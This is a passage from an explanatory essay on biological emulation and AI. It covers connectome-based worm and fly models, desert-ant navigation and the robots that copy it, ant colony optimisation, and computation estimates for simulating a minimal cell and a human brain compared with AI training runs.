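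The team concluded that the worm connectome served only as a source of rich, changing activity, and that a randomly connected network would have done as well. Reviewers for the journal *eLife* pointed out that the team hadn't tested a random network. One added that worms also move in rhythmic waves, so their wiring might supply a useful rhythm. Although the experiment doesn't copy Eon's method exactly, it shows that convincing movement is no evidence of a faithful brain model when another trained network mostly controls the body.

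Shiu and colleagues had run the relevant kind of control for feeding by shuffling the connections, and the embodied fly needs one too. Carboncopies, a group that promotes research on brain emulation, adds that researchers must check whether activity inside the simulated brain matches activity in a real one, because behaviour alone is not enough. Jain and Lichtman propose a similar standard for understanding a circuit, which includes predicting the effects of silencing neurons or cutting connections. The digital sphinx can't usefully predict those effects in either animal.

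According to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026), a connectome of a male fly with about 166,700 neurons, including those in the ventral nerve cord, became available later in 2026. Programmers soon posted videos of it playing the games *Doom* and *Beat Saber*. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations whose code he could find. Most did not run a complete loop from the senses through the connectome to movement. The *Beat Saber* player could play only the one song it had learned and made little use of visual input. Other projects added so much training on top of the connectome, or inside it, that the original wiring hardly mattered. Mineault still expects the new map to help, because modellers can now follow signals from the brain to the nerves that move the legs.

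### Testing neuroscience on a microchip

Missing data may not be the only obstacle. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried a version of Lazebnik's radio thought experiment on a real device, the MOS 6502. This chip from 1975 has about 3,500 transistors and was used in early home computers. An accurate simulation let them record every transistor at every moment and disable any of them, which is far more access than any neuroscientist has to an animal's nervous system.

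Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours, and applied standard methods from neuroscience. They disabled transistors one at a time. Some of these changes stopped only one game, because that game happened to depend on the small logical step the transistor performed. It would be a mistake to call such a transistor a "*Donkey Kong* transistor". The researchers also found transistors whose activity was related to the brightness of points on the screen, though controlling brightness wasn't their function. Averaging the activity of whole regions produced rhythms somewhat like brain waves. Another statistical method picked out the chip's clock signal, but they recognised it only because they already knew the chip had a clock.

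The analyses didn't reveal how the chip works. They didn't recover the organisation an engineer would describe, in which one part holds numbers, another adds them and a third decodes instructions.

Critics often object that a chip is too unlike a brain for a fair comparison. Engineers designed the chip to carry out instructions in sequence, and losing one transistor can stop it, whereas brains work in parallel and often tolerate the loss of neurons. Methods that fail on a chip might therefore succeed on a brain. Jonas and Kording acknowledged such differences but thought that methods should work on a simple, fully known system before anyone trusts them on a complicated one. Critics can also object that three games are a poor set of experiments, and that a good experimenter would feed the chip chosen pairs of numbers and look for the part that adds them. This objection has some merit, because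 Chalfie worked out the touch circuit by testing a specific idea rather than by searching through recordings for patterns.

The simulation that Jonas and Kording used is at least as relevant here as their result. Enthusiasts made it by photographing the chip, tracing its wires and calculating how the transistors would switch, and it ran the original games. They could copy the chip from its wiring diagram without working out which part did the adding, because its transistors all work in much the same, well-understood way. So people can emulate a system without the higher-level explanation that Jonas and Kording were looking for, if they know how the components behave. Biologists have the worm's wiring diagram but don't know enough about how its components behave.

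### What follows for AI

Anyone trying to reach AGI by emulating a human brain would lack the same kinds of measurements that are missing for the worm, but on a vastly larger scale. The fly models offer some hope, because knowing what a circuit does can make up for some of the missing measurements. But no one has yet emulated even a whole fly this way.

Engineers who train an artificial network don't need to recover the values that evolution and experience gave an animal's nervous system, because training produces new ones that work for the task. The digital sphinx, a small example, failed completely as a model of a fly's brain, but the body walked, which would be enough for someone who only wanted a walking machine.

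A sceptic can reply that the sphinx only imitated recorded steps. It couldn't look for food, learn to avoid a harmful meal or decide when to rest, and perhaps such flexible behaviour depends on the features missing from the worm models. If so, the failure of those models would be evidence about intelligence in general. To support this argument, researchers would have to look beyond copies of the worm and find a cognitive task at which artificial systems keep failing, however they are built and trained, unless they include a counterpart of neuromodulation or some other biological feature.

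We could infer much about the pace of AI from slow progress on the worm only if similar difficulties slowed both. Worm researchers have struggled largely because it is hard to measure what hundreds of tiny, nearly unique cells do to one another inside a moving animal a millimetre long. People building artificial networks don't have to make those measurements.

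## Ants: which abilities are explained and which have been copied

Researchers who study desert ants mostly began with a task, as Chomsky recommended, rather than with a wiring diagram, as worm researchers did. They asked how an ant finds its way home. A *Cataglyphis* ant can wander more than 100 metres over flat desert looking for food, then run almost straight back to its nest. Navigation is probably the best-understood ant ability, and engineers have copied parts of it. Biologists know much less about the neurons involved, so ants are a good test of how much people can build with partial understanding.

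### How an ant keeps track of home

The ant's main method of navigating is path integration, the running record of direction and distance that Chomsky mentioned. It gets its direction from the sky. Air scatters sunlight and polarises it, so the light waves vibrate mostly in one direction. That direction varies across the sky in a pattern arranged around the sun. A small region at the top of each eye detects the pattern in ultraviolet light, so the ant can tell which way it is facing even when it can't see the sun. It measures distance mainly by its steps.

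The ant then has to add up the parts of its journey. If it walks a distance d in a direction θ, measured clockwise from north, it moves d sin θ to the east and d cos θ to the north. Over a whole trip its position relative to the nest is

east = Σ d sin θ, north = Σ d cos θ

and the way home, called the home vector, is the same distance in the opposite direction.

Suppose an ant walks 10 m east, 10 m north and 5 m west. It is now 5 m east and 10 m north of the nest, so its home vector is 5 m west and 10 m south. The straight-line distance is √(5² + 10²) ≈ 11.2 m, and the direction is about 27 degrees west of south. The ant doesn't need to remember its 25 m route, only the home vector. It keeps updating the vector on the way back and starts searching for the nest when the vector reaches zero.

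### Ants on stilts

Honeybees judge how far they have flown by optic flow, the movement of the scene across their eyes. Desert ants don't depend on this much, since they can judge distance fairly well in darkness. They don't seem to go by how much energy they use either, because carrying a load makes little difference to their estimates. In *The Ant Odometer* (2006), Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf changed the length of ants' legs to test whether the ants keep track of their steps.

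The researchers trained ants to walk 10 m along a channel from their nest to a feeder. They caught some of the ants there and glued pig bristles to their legs as stilts, or cut their legs short. Then they put the ants in a parallel channel and noted where they began searching for the nest. If an ant takes N steps of length s on the way out, then Ns = 10 m. If it takes N steps of length s′ on the way back, it should stop after

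Ns′ = 10 × s′/s metres

so ants on stilts should walk too far and ants with short legs should stop too soon. The ants did both. The researchers then returned them to the nest and tested them again once they had walked out to the feeder on their altered legs. There were 25 ants in each group.

| Legs | Search distance, legs altered at the feeder | Search distance, same legs both ways |
|---|---|---|
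| Stilts | 15.3 m | 10.55 m |
| Unaltered | 10.2 m | not retested |
| Feet removed | 6.95 m | 9.55 m |
| Cut halfway up the shin | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

The right-hand column makes the experiment convincing. If the surgery had confused the ants, they should still have misjudged the distance in the second test, but they were roughly correct.

"Step counting" is a slight simplification. *Estimation of homing distance in desert ants* explains that the ant also allows for the length of its steps, which changes with its speed and load. Stilts probably fooled the ants because their legs moved much as usual while each step covered more ground. The experiment gave researchers a mechanistic understanding of how the ant measures distance, but they changed only the legs, so they couldn't tell where in the brain the ant keeps its total.

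### A possible circuit, found in bees

Stone, Webb and colleagues (2017) made the best-known proposal in *An anatomically constrained model for path integration in the bee brain*. They recorded from neurons in nocturnal rainforest bees while showing the bees simulated flight. Neurons that respond to polarised light and neurons that respond to speed met in the central complex, a region in the middle of the insect brain. Electron microscope images of this region showed cells that could keep a running total of the distance and direction travelled.

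The team built a model from these findings. As *Reinforcement learning as a robotics-inspired framework for insect navigation* describes it, one set of neurons represents the bee's heading along eight directions, 45 degrees apart. Another set adds up the bee's speed, with the heading neurons controlling how much each cell gains. In an idealised version, moving a distance d in direction θ changes the total in the cell for direction φ by

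−d cos(θ − φ)

so a cell gains most when the insect moves directly away from the cell's direction. After the ant's walk in the example above, the eight cells would hold these totals:

| Cell's direction | Total |
|---|---|
| North | −10.0 |
| North-east | −10.6 |
| East | −5.0 |
| South-east | 3.5 |
| South | 10.0 |
| South-west | 10.6 |
| West | 5.0 |
| North-west | −3.5 |

South-west and south have the highest totals, and a smooth curve through all eight totals peaks at 27 degrees west of south, with a height of 11.2. The cells have therefore stored the home vector. Neurons can't fire at negative rates, so the cells in the model start from a baseline and go up or down. To get home, the insect compares this pattern with its current heading and turns to reduce the difference. Le Moël, Stone and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation*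 that, with a few hypothetical additions, the same circuit could store the way to food and let the insect take shortcuts between feeding places.

Researchers have strong evidence that ants do path integration, but they have inferred the circuit from other insects. Even in bees, Stone's team called the cells only "potential" integrators, although Edinburgh Neuroscience announced in *Bee brain neuronal network responsible for navigation* (2017) that the network had been found. Bees and ants also measure distance differently, so the circuit that receives optic flow in bees would need to receive information from the legs in ants.

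Anatomy gives some support for applying the model to ants. *A multi-resolution imaging and analysis pipeline for comparative circuit reconstruction in insects* (Gillet, Sayre and colleagues, 2026) traces the neurons thought to track heading in six species, including an army ant. Their layout was nearly the same in all six and much like that of the fruit fly, though some of these insects' lineages separated over 400 million years ago. The connections between these neurons can still differ in detail. In a sweat bee, the only one of the six whose connections the team analysed synapse by synapse, two types of heading cell form a direct loop, whereas in the fly the loop runs through a third type.

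Experiments on ants can also test the idea indirectly. In Stone's model, neurons have a maximum firing rate, so they cannot store a very long home vector. Misiek, Philippides and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *Emergent Control of Ant Learning Walks in a Mobile Robot* that a desert ant's uncertainty grows with the length of its home vector, not with the total distance it has walked. A storage limit would produce this pattern, but they caution that other causes are possible.

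### Remembering what the route looks like

Errors in path integration build up, so ants also learn what their surroundings look like. *A Model of Ant Route Navigation Driven by Scene Familiarity* suggested that an ant could find its way without a map by turning on the spot, comparing each view with everything it saw on earlier trips home, and walking in whichever direction looks most familiar. The ant would only need to recognise views, which requires much less memory than recalling them.

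Ardin, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Using an Insect Mushroom Body Circuit to Encode Route Memory*, asked whether this could work in the mushroom body, a part of the insect brain involved in memory. They took a model of how fruit flies learn smells, gave it more neurons, changed the learning rule and fed it images instead of smells. Each image's 360 pixels drive 360 input neurons. These connect at random to 20,000 Kenyon cells, each of which receives 10 inputs and fires only if several are active together, so an image activates only about 200 Kenyon cells, or 1%. All 20,000 connect to a single output neuron. When the simulated ant stores a view, the connections from the active cells to the output neuron weaken almost to zero. If the ant sees that view again, the output neuron barely fires, which marks the view as familiar.

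We can estimate how many views such a memory could hold. If each view silences a random 1% of the connections, the share still working after m views is

0.99^m

After 80 views, 45% are left, so an unfamiliar view would still reach the output neuron through about 90 of its 200 cells. After 500 views, it would reach the neuron through only one or two, and nearly everything would look familiar. The calculation is rough because Kenyon cells share inputs and don't fire independently, but it is consistent with the team's estimate of hundreds of images.

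The researchers reconstructed the grassy field site where they had tracked 15 ants, and trained the model on views 10 cm apart along each ant's 8 m route. The simulated ant then tried to follow the route using views alone. Whenever it strayed more than 20 cm, they counted an error and put it back. It averaged 2.6 errors per route, compared with 18.7 when it chose directions at random and 1.1 when it could compare its current view with every stored image pixel by pixel.

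The ants' routes and surroundings were real, but the circuit came from flies, and the team had no recordings from ant neurons to check it against. In ants, the mushroom body grows or reorganises when they begin foraging, and *Investigating visual navigation using spiking neural network models* (Jesusanmi, Azevedo Amin and colleagues, 2024) cites brain-lesion experiments that support its role in visual memory. These findings are good evidence that ants use this region for visual memory, but weaker evidence of how it works.

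### Robots that find their way home

In *AntBot*, Dupeyroux, Serres and Viollet (2019) tested path integration in a six-legged robot of the same name. AntBot finds its heading with two light sensors under rotating polarising filters, and estimates distance by combining its step count with optic flow from 12 more sensors. With only 14 pixels in total, it returned to its starting point with an average error of 0.67% of the distance travelled, or 6.7 cm for every 10 m. According to CNRS's *The first walking robot that moves without GPS*, rotating the filters reduced the cost of the compass from over €78,000 to a few hundred euros. The engineers needed to know what the ant measures and how it combines the measurements, but not which neurons do this.

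Misiek's team copied a more complicated behavior, the short trips a desert ant makes around its nest before it starts foraging. The ant often stops to turn and look, and its trips get longer and straighter over time. The team proposed that the ant compares the nest direction given by path integration with the direction suggested by its visual memory. It circles and keeps looking while the two disagree, and heads outward when they agree.

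They tried this on a wheeled robot on a university lawn, training it from scratch six times. Its first walks reached an average of 4.2 m from the "nest". Its later ones reached 15.2 m, with fewer than half as many turns per minute. When it had to find the nest by sight, the centre of its search moved from 13.9 m away to 1.8 m. Using path integration, it came back to within 2.1 m on average after walks averaging 51.8 m. Misiek and colleagues compare this with a median error of 5.9 m in desert ants after 50 m. But the robot circled near home and never got more than about 27 m away, so the ants had the harder task if their path took them farther out.

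The robot added up the disagreement between its two estimates and turned to look when the sum reached a threshold, so its turns were fairly evenly spaced. Real ants space their turns in a similar way, though they turn more often, so the researchers suggested that ants may be adding up an error too.

Honeybees make short learning flights around the hive. *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights* (Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues, 2026) applied this strategy to a small drone. The drone flew around its home while path integration supplied a home vector for each camera image, and a neural network learned to predict the vector from the image. The drone could then fly far away, return by path integration and correct its remaining error by sight. It got within half a metre of home on every flight of 30 to 110 m, using a 3.4-kilobyte network. With a 42-kilobyte network, it succeeded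 on 70% of flights of 200 to 600 m in wind.

The drone is only loosely based on a bee. The engineers took the overall strategy from the insect and replaced parts of it with whatever worked better. The drone has a gyroscope instead of a sky compass, and the team usually trained its network on a laptop. In their comparison, a method closer to the mushroom body performed less well. Ou and colleagues write that scientists understand path integration down to the neurons but are less sure how visual memory works. They may overstate how well path integration is understood, at least in ants, but the drone works without a full account of either.

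### An algorithm from pheromone trails

Desert heat destroys pheromones almost at once, but many other ants use them to mark trails. In 1989 Goss and colleagues gave Argentine ants a bridge with one branch twice as long as the other. Most of the ants ended up on the short branch, though none of them had compared the two. Ants that happened to take the short branch came back sooner, so its trail built up faster and attracted more ants.

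In the early 1990s Marco Dorigo and colleagues turned this into a method for finding short routes, now known as ant colony optimisation. Simulated ants choose between paths in proportion to the pheromone on them. After each round, some of the pheromone evaporates and every ant adds more to the path it took, with less for a longer path:

new pheromone = (1 − ρ) × old pheromone + Σ Q/L

Here ρ is the fraction that evaporates, L is the length of an ant's path, and Q is a constant.

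Suppose two paths, 10 m and 20 m long, each start with one unit of pheromone. Half the pheromone evaporates each round (ρ = 0.5), and each ant deposits Q = 10 divided by the length of its path. If five ants take each path, the short one ends the round with 0.5 + 5 × 1 = 5.5 units and the long one with 0.5 + 5 × 0.5 = 3. About 65% of the ants will take the short path in the next round, and about 74% in the round after that. With many cities instead of two paths, the same process can find good delivery routes, though usually with no guarantee that they are the best.

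Dorigo's team needed to know one fact about how colonies behave, but not how an ant smells a trail or what makes it turn. They also changed the biology where it suited them. The simulated ants measure their path and adjust how much pheromone they leave, which the real ants on the bridge didn't have to do. The program does one job that a colony also does, without modelling an ant.

### What nobody has explained or copied

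A sceptic can fairly answer that engineers have copied only a few of an ant's abilities. Nobody can yet explain how an ant's whole brain produces its behaviour, and by late 2026 no team appears to have published a complete connectome of one. Biologists have complete connectomes for the fruit fly, including one of the male's central nervous system, which *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) calls the largest brain map so far. Gillet's team imaged the army ant's central complex, but only selected parts in enough detail to show synapses.

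There is also a coarser map of the clonal raider ant. Rockefeller University's *A new reference brain could make the clonal raider ant a go-to* reports that researchers combined images of 40 brains into one reference brain with 11 labelled regions. The map shows where the regions are, but not which neurons connect. Only two other ant species have a reference brain, each based on a single ant.

The raider ants are genetically identical and nearly the same size, but their brains varied more than the team expected. The brains differed greatly in size, and the mushroom bodies tilted left in half of them and right in the other half. The researchers suggest, but haven't shown, that such differences might be related to division of labour, since some ants prefer to look after the young and others to forage.

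In one older theory of division of labour, each ant starts a task when the need for it passes that ant's own threshold. If ant A begins feeding larvae when they are slightly hungry and ant B only when they are very hungry, A will do most of the feeding, and B will step in if A disappears. In 2000 Krieger and colleagues copied a simple form of this division of labour, using a similar rule to share out foraging among small robots. Biologists still need to explain what sets the thresholds in an ant's brain and how experience changes them.

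The robots also learn in much easier conditions than ants do. Misiek's robot finished each round of training within an hour, whereas desert ants learn over several days of changing light and weather. After every walk, someone had to put the robot back on the exact nest position and reset its path integration. It had no way to switch from learning walks to long foraging trips. Ardin's model never erases stored views, so if it kept storing new ones, it would eventually classify every view as familiar. AntBot, the wheeled robot and the drone were not built to pick anything up, while an ant can seize an insect, adjust its grip and drag it home over rough ground.

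Misiek's robot also uses far more power than an ant. It weighs 15 kg and carries a battery that holds about 444 watt-hours, so it would use 111 watts on average if the battery lasted four hours. A desert ant weighs a few milligrams and probably uses well under a milliwatt, which is less than a hundred-thousandth as much. Much of the robot's power goes into moving its own weight, so we can't use these figures to compare its computer with the ant's brain. Anyone building an ant-sized robot will have to close most of this gap, but an AGI running in a data centre would not have to.

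## How much computation it would take to simulate living things

Biologists lack the measurements to copy an ant's brain, but a sceptic can also object that no computer could run the copy. In a book extract in Scientific American, Sebastian Seung thought that simulating every atom in a human brain was out of the question unless our remote descendants survive for "galactic time scales". He was discussing a last resort, in case wiring diagrams and models of neurons prove too crude. The computation a simulation needs depends on how much detail it includes. Researchers have modelled the minimal cell JCVI-syn3A at several levels of detail, which shows how much difference this makes.

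### Every atom in a minimal cell

The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation (such as an addition or multiplication) on numbers with decimal places. In a method called molecular dynamics, the computer works out the force on every atom, moves each atom a tiny distance, and repeats. The cost is

atoms × steps × operations per atom in each step

For one cell cycle of syn3A, we can assume the following:

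| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms | 6 billion | the model by Stevens and colleagues |
| Time to simulate | 105 minutes (6,300 seconds) | measurements of real cells |
| Length of a step | 2 femtoseconds (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds) | common practice |
| Operations per atom in each step | 1,000 | a rough guess |

The cycle then takes 3.15 × 10¹⁸ steps, and the total is

6 × 10⁹ × 3.15 × 10¹⁸ × 1,000 ≈ 2 × 10³¹ FLOP

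The number of atoms is uncertain, but not by enough to matter. Nearly half of the model's material is water outside the cell, which gives the cell realistic surroundings. NVIDIA quotes Zaida Luthey-Schulten, who led the work on simulating the cell's life cycle, as saying a minimal cell needs 2 billion atoms. The calculation also ignores the cell's growth, which roughly doubles its contents.

*Multi-Scale Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (2024) explains that a simulation's time step has to be a fraction of the period of the fastest vibration in the system. Bonds to hydrogen atoms vibrate about once every 10 femtoseconds, so a step usually lasts one femtosecond, or two if the program holds those bonds rigid.

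The guess of 1,000 operations is probably low. Water has about 100 atoms per cubic nanometre, so each atom has about 400 neighbours within one nanometre, a typical range for these calculations. If the computer handles each pair once, there are 200 pairs per atom, so 1,000 operations allows only five per pair. Real programs need several times more operations per pair, so the total could be closer to 10³².

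Even this much computation wouldn't simulate a living cell. Stevens and colleagues note that their method covers only physical interactions between molecules, not chemical reactions. The simulated molecules would drift and collide, but the cell couldn't digest sugar or copy its DNA. To include reactions at this level, the computer would have to calculate how the electrons behave, which takes far more computation.

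### The same cell, molecule by molecule

The 2026 simulation in which syn3A grows and divides used much less computation, about 300 GPU-hours per cell by the Center for Quantitative Cell Biology's figures. Suppose the team ran everything on NVIDIA A100 chips, which can do at most 19.5 trillion 32-bit operations a second. Each cell then took at most

300 × 3,600 × 1.95 × 10¹³ ≈ 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

This is about a trillionth of the computation needed to simulate every atom. It is probably an overestimate, since programs rarely run a chip at its peak speed.

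Tracking fewer objects and taking longer time steps roughly explain the reduction in computation. The cell has about 63,000 proteins, compared with 6 billion atoms in the atomic model, so there are about 100,000 times fewer objects. According to Stevens and colleagues, simulations of this type also take steps of about a microsecond, which is 500 million times longer than the atomic model's two femtoseconds. Together these would reduce the computation by a factor of 5 × 10¹³. The actual reduction is smaller because the team also had to simulate the chromosome, the RNA and the metabolism.

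Coarse-graining a simulation means leaving out detail. It works when that detail affects the result only through some average. For example, water molecules constantly collide with a protein. A coarse-grained simulation replaces those collisions with random moves whose size depends on one measured number, the diffusion coefficient. This loses nothing important if all that matters is how fast the protein wanders.

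Kearney and Flegg (2025), in *Particle-based simulation of non-elementary bimolecular kinetics*, describe several levels of detail between atoms and simple equations.

| Method | What it tracks | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular dynamics | every atom | chemical reactions |
| Particle-based simulation | the exact position of each reacting molecule | individual water molecules and, usually, forces between molecules |
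| Grid simulation | the molecules in each small cube | positions within a cube |
| Random counting | the number of each kind of molecule | all positions |
| Rate equations | average concentrations | positions and chance |

The syn3A team considers it infeasible on current hardware to track the exact position of every molecule in a cell. They simulated the proteins and RNA on a grid and used equations for the small molecules.

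Kearney and Flegg also developed a way to save computation on enzymes. An enzyme binds a molecule, called its substrate, and then either converts it into something else or lets it go unchanged. If it lets go 99 times for every conversion, a program that follows every event has to simulate 100 bindings, 99 releases and one conversion. But if binding is fast compared with the rate at which the substrate runs out, one equation gives the overall result:

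ds/dt = −k₂e₀s / (K_m + s)

Here s is the substrate concentration, e₀ is the enzyme concentration, k₂ is how fast a bound enzyme converts its substrate, and K_m is the substrate concentration at which the enzyme works at half its top speed. Biochemists have used this equation for about a century, but it describes averages. Kearney and Flegg found a rule that gives individual molecules the same behaviour, so their program can skip the 199 other events. They used it to simulate a model of a biological clock.

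Modellers can also leave out too much. Random variation in a count of n molecules is typically about √n. The median protein in *E. coli* has 526 copies per cell, so its number varies by about 4%, which a modeller can often ignore. If a protein has only five copies, its number varies by about 45%, and an equation for the average could be badly misleading. To simplify safely, modellers need to know something about what matters in the cell or have a more detailed simulation to check against.

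Stevens and colleagues used a level of detail much closer to atoms, with each bead in their model standing for up to four heavy atoms and their attached hydrogens. They estimate that this makes simulations about 1,000 times faster, which would reduce the computation needed for a full cell cycle to around 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. They hoped to simulate 10 to 100 microseconds, at most one 63-millionth of the cycle.

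Progress since then has been slow. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes a version with half the real cell's diameter, and about an eighth of its volume, to reduce the computation needed. BioExcel's *Whole cell model to probe interactions at many distances and timescales* reports a successful 100-nanosecond simulation of a scaled-down cell. Part of the problem was that the simulation software, GROMACS, which dates from the 1990s, could handle only about 179 million particles. BioExcel's programmers have raised the limit to 1.4 billion, but the simulations can still become unstable over longer times.

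### Compared with training an AI model

As of September 2026, the largest known training run for an AI model was that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the research institute Epoch AI. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) cited the same estimate. Developers often keep these figures secret, so someone may have done a larger run. The estimates also cover only the final training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* notes that GPT-5 probably took more computation than its predecessor once experiments are included.

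Simulating every atom of the bacterium syn3A through one cell cycle would take about 40,000 times as much computation as training Grok 4. Simulating it molecule by molecule took about one 25-millionth as much. So whether current computers can simulate syn3A depends on the level of detail.

The gap at the atomic level might also close. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a training run would reach 2 × 10³¹ FLOP between six and seven years after Grok 4. The pace may not last, since Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that newly sold AI computing capacity is growing only about 2.5-fold a year. AI training also uses less precise numbers than molecular dynamics needs, so each of its operations takes less computing power.

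*E. coli* is larger, but not so large that simulating it is hopeless. The figures below assume a volume of one cubic micrometre and a cell cycle of one hour, although the bacterium can divide in 20 minutes in a rich broth.

| | Syn3A | *E. coli* |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms | 6 × 10⁹ | about 10¹¹ |
| Proteins | about 63,000 | about 2 million |
| FLOP for one cycle, atom by atom | 2 × 10³¹ | 2 × 10³² |
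| FLOP for one cycle, molecule by molecule | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 4 × 10²⁰ |

The last figure for *E. coli* assumes that the computation needed rises in proportion to the number of proteins and the length of the cycle. It is only a guide, because *E. coli* has many more kinds of reaction. It corresponds to about 5,400 GPU-hours, roughly a third of what the syn3A team used for its 50 cells. Even if the figure is ten times too low, a large computing centre could run the simulation, but biologists lack the information to put into it, such as reaction rates and the functions of hundreds of genes.

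### Why more chips don't solve the problem

At the atomic level, the number of time steps is harder to overcome than the total computation. A computing centre can divide the atoms among thousands of chips, but it can't divide the steps in the same way, because each step starts from the positions the previous one produced.

The largest AI data centre Epoch AI knew of in September 2026 had the computing power of about 700,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. If they all ran at their 32-bit peak and never had to wait for one another, they could do 2 × 10³¹ FLOP in about 13,000 years. In practice they would have to wait, so it would take longer. *Anton 3* (Shaw and Moraes, 2021) reports that the supercomputer of the same name, designed for molecular dynamics, can simulate 100 microseconds of a million atoms' motion per day. At that speed, 105 minutes of cell time would take about 170,000 years, and the cell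 has thousands of times more than a million atoms. The chip company Cerebras claims a record of 1.1 million simulation steps a second, but not yet for biological molecules. Even at that speed, the steps for 105 minutes of cell time would take about 90,000 years.

To finish in one year, a computer would have to complete each step in about 10 picoseconds (10⁻¹¹ seconds). The clock of a 3-gigahertz chip ticks about once every 330 picoseconds, so the chip would have to complete more than 30 steps per tick. Light travels only three millimetres in 10 picoseconds, so chips would have little time to exchange data with each other during a step.

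As more chips are added to a simulation, each handles fewer atoms, until the chips spend most of their time waiting for data. *The Specialized High-Performance Network on Anton 3* (2022) notes that communication between chips is improving more slowly than their computing capacity. So using ten times as many chips, or chips that are ten times faster, doesn't make a long simulation finish ten times sooner.

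Researchers are trying to take longer steps instead. *Score dynamics* (2023) describes a neural network that learns from ordinary simulations to jump ahead by picoseconds. Olsson, Schreiner and Viguera Diez (2025), in *Transferable Generative Models Bridge Femtosecond to Nanosecond Time-Step Molecular Dynamics*, aim for nanoseconds. The syn3A cycle would need 6.3 × 10¹² nanosecond steps, which would take about ten weeks at a million steps a second. But a neural network takes longer to compute each step, and a method that works on small molecules may not work in a crowded cell. This is also a form of coarse-graining, since the network skips what happens during each jump.

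### How much detail a brain needs

People need to simulate a brain's atoms only if thinking depends on that much detail. A computer chip's calculations clearly don't. The MOS 6502, the chip that Jonas and Kording studied, takes about two microseconds to add two small numbers, which counts as one operation. Simulating the roughly 3 × 10²⁰ atoms in its silicon during that addition would take 3 × 10³² FLOP, assuming the same amount of computation per atom. That is more than the estimate for the whole life of a syn3A cell.

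Nobody designed the brain to work regardless of where its atoms are, as engineers did with the chip. But the brain's molecules are always jostling at random, and people think much the same way with a slight fever, so thoughts seem unlikely to depend on the exact positions of atoms. They could still depend on details smaller than whole neurons.

Neuroscientists have argued bitterly about what counts as simulating a brain. In 2009 Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's brain. Henry Markram, who ran the rival Blue Brain project, wrote to IBM's chief technology officer and called it a scam. He objected that Modha's neurons were far too simple, whereas his own each had hundreds of electrical compartments. Sebastian Seung pointed out that Markram had no clear test of success either, since anyone can solve a huge number of equations and call the result a brain.

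In 2004 Eugene Izhikevich compared how much computation several models of a neuron require. Multiplying his figures by the 86 billion neurons in a human brain gives totals that vary greatly with the model.

| What the simulation includes | FLOP/s for a human brain |
|---|---|
| Neurons that add up their inputs and fire at a threshold | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Neurons with realistic electrical currents | 10¹⁷ |
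| The same, with 300 compartments per neuron | 3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Every atom | 7 × 10⁴³ |

The first three rows leave out the computation needed to pass signals through synapses. The last row assumes that the brain has about as many atoms as 1.4 kg of water.

The same figures show that a lack of computing power isn't what prevents people from simulating the worm *C. elegans*. Simulating its 302 neurons with realistic electrical currents would take less than 4 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, and a modern phone can do over a thousand times that.

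Joseph Carlsmith examined the human brain in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He wanted to know how much computation would be enough to do the brain's tasks as well as the brain does them, which might be less than a faithful copy needs. One of his methods starts from synapses. If a brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receives 0.1 to 1 signals a second on average, and each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP to process, the range is

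10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s

to

10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to match the human brain's abilities, given the right software. One H100 chip can do about that many low-precision operations per second at peak, though a brain-sized program might need more memory than one chip has.

Critics can object that nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to simulate a synapse's signal, and the experts Carlsmith consulted disagreed about it. His range would be too low if important processing happens inside neurons or in other brain cells, but it could also be too high. The roboticist Hans Moravec had compared the retina with computer programs that detect edges and motion, then scaled up to the whole brain. He got about 10¹⁴ operations a second, though such programs do only part of what a retina does.

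The brain's energy use gives an upper limit on its computation. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A brain uses about 20 watts, so it can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. This was one of Carlsmith's reasons for doubting that anyone would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s to match a brain. The limit doesn't apply to reversible computation, which erases nothing, but there is little evidence that brains compute that way.

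Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) gave a reason to suspect that simple neuron models leave out too much. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, they trained artificial networks to predict, to the millisecond, when one neuron from a rat's cortex would fire. The networks needed five to eight layers. When the researchers removed the neuron's NMDA receptors, one hidden layer was enough, which means that much of the complexity came from how those receptors respond to voltage. Carlsmith estimated that if every neuron in a human brain needed a network like this, the total would be about 10²¹ FLOP/s.

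We can't tell from that total how much computation a brain needs, though. The network imitated a detailed computer model of a neuron, not a living neuron, and an artificial network may be an inefficient way to do that. In 2023 Spieler and colleagues matched the same behaviour using fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers instead of the earlier network's millions. We also don't know whether thinking requires every neuron's timing to be right to the millisecond. The fly model by Shiu and colleagues used a very simple rule for every neuron and still predicted one feeding movement well.

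### Adding up evolution

Running a mind takes computation, and so does finding the right program to run. AI developers do much of that search during training. In a 2020 draft report, also for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra compared the computation needed for the search with several biological quantities. The smallest was the computation in one human life up to about age 30, which is 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much.

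The largest was the whole of evolution since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment do about 10²⁵ FLOP/s between them, largely because tiny animals such as worms are so numerous. Over about 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is

10²⁵ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

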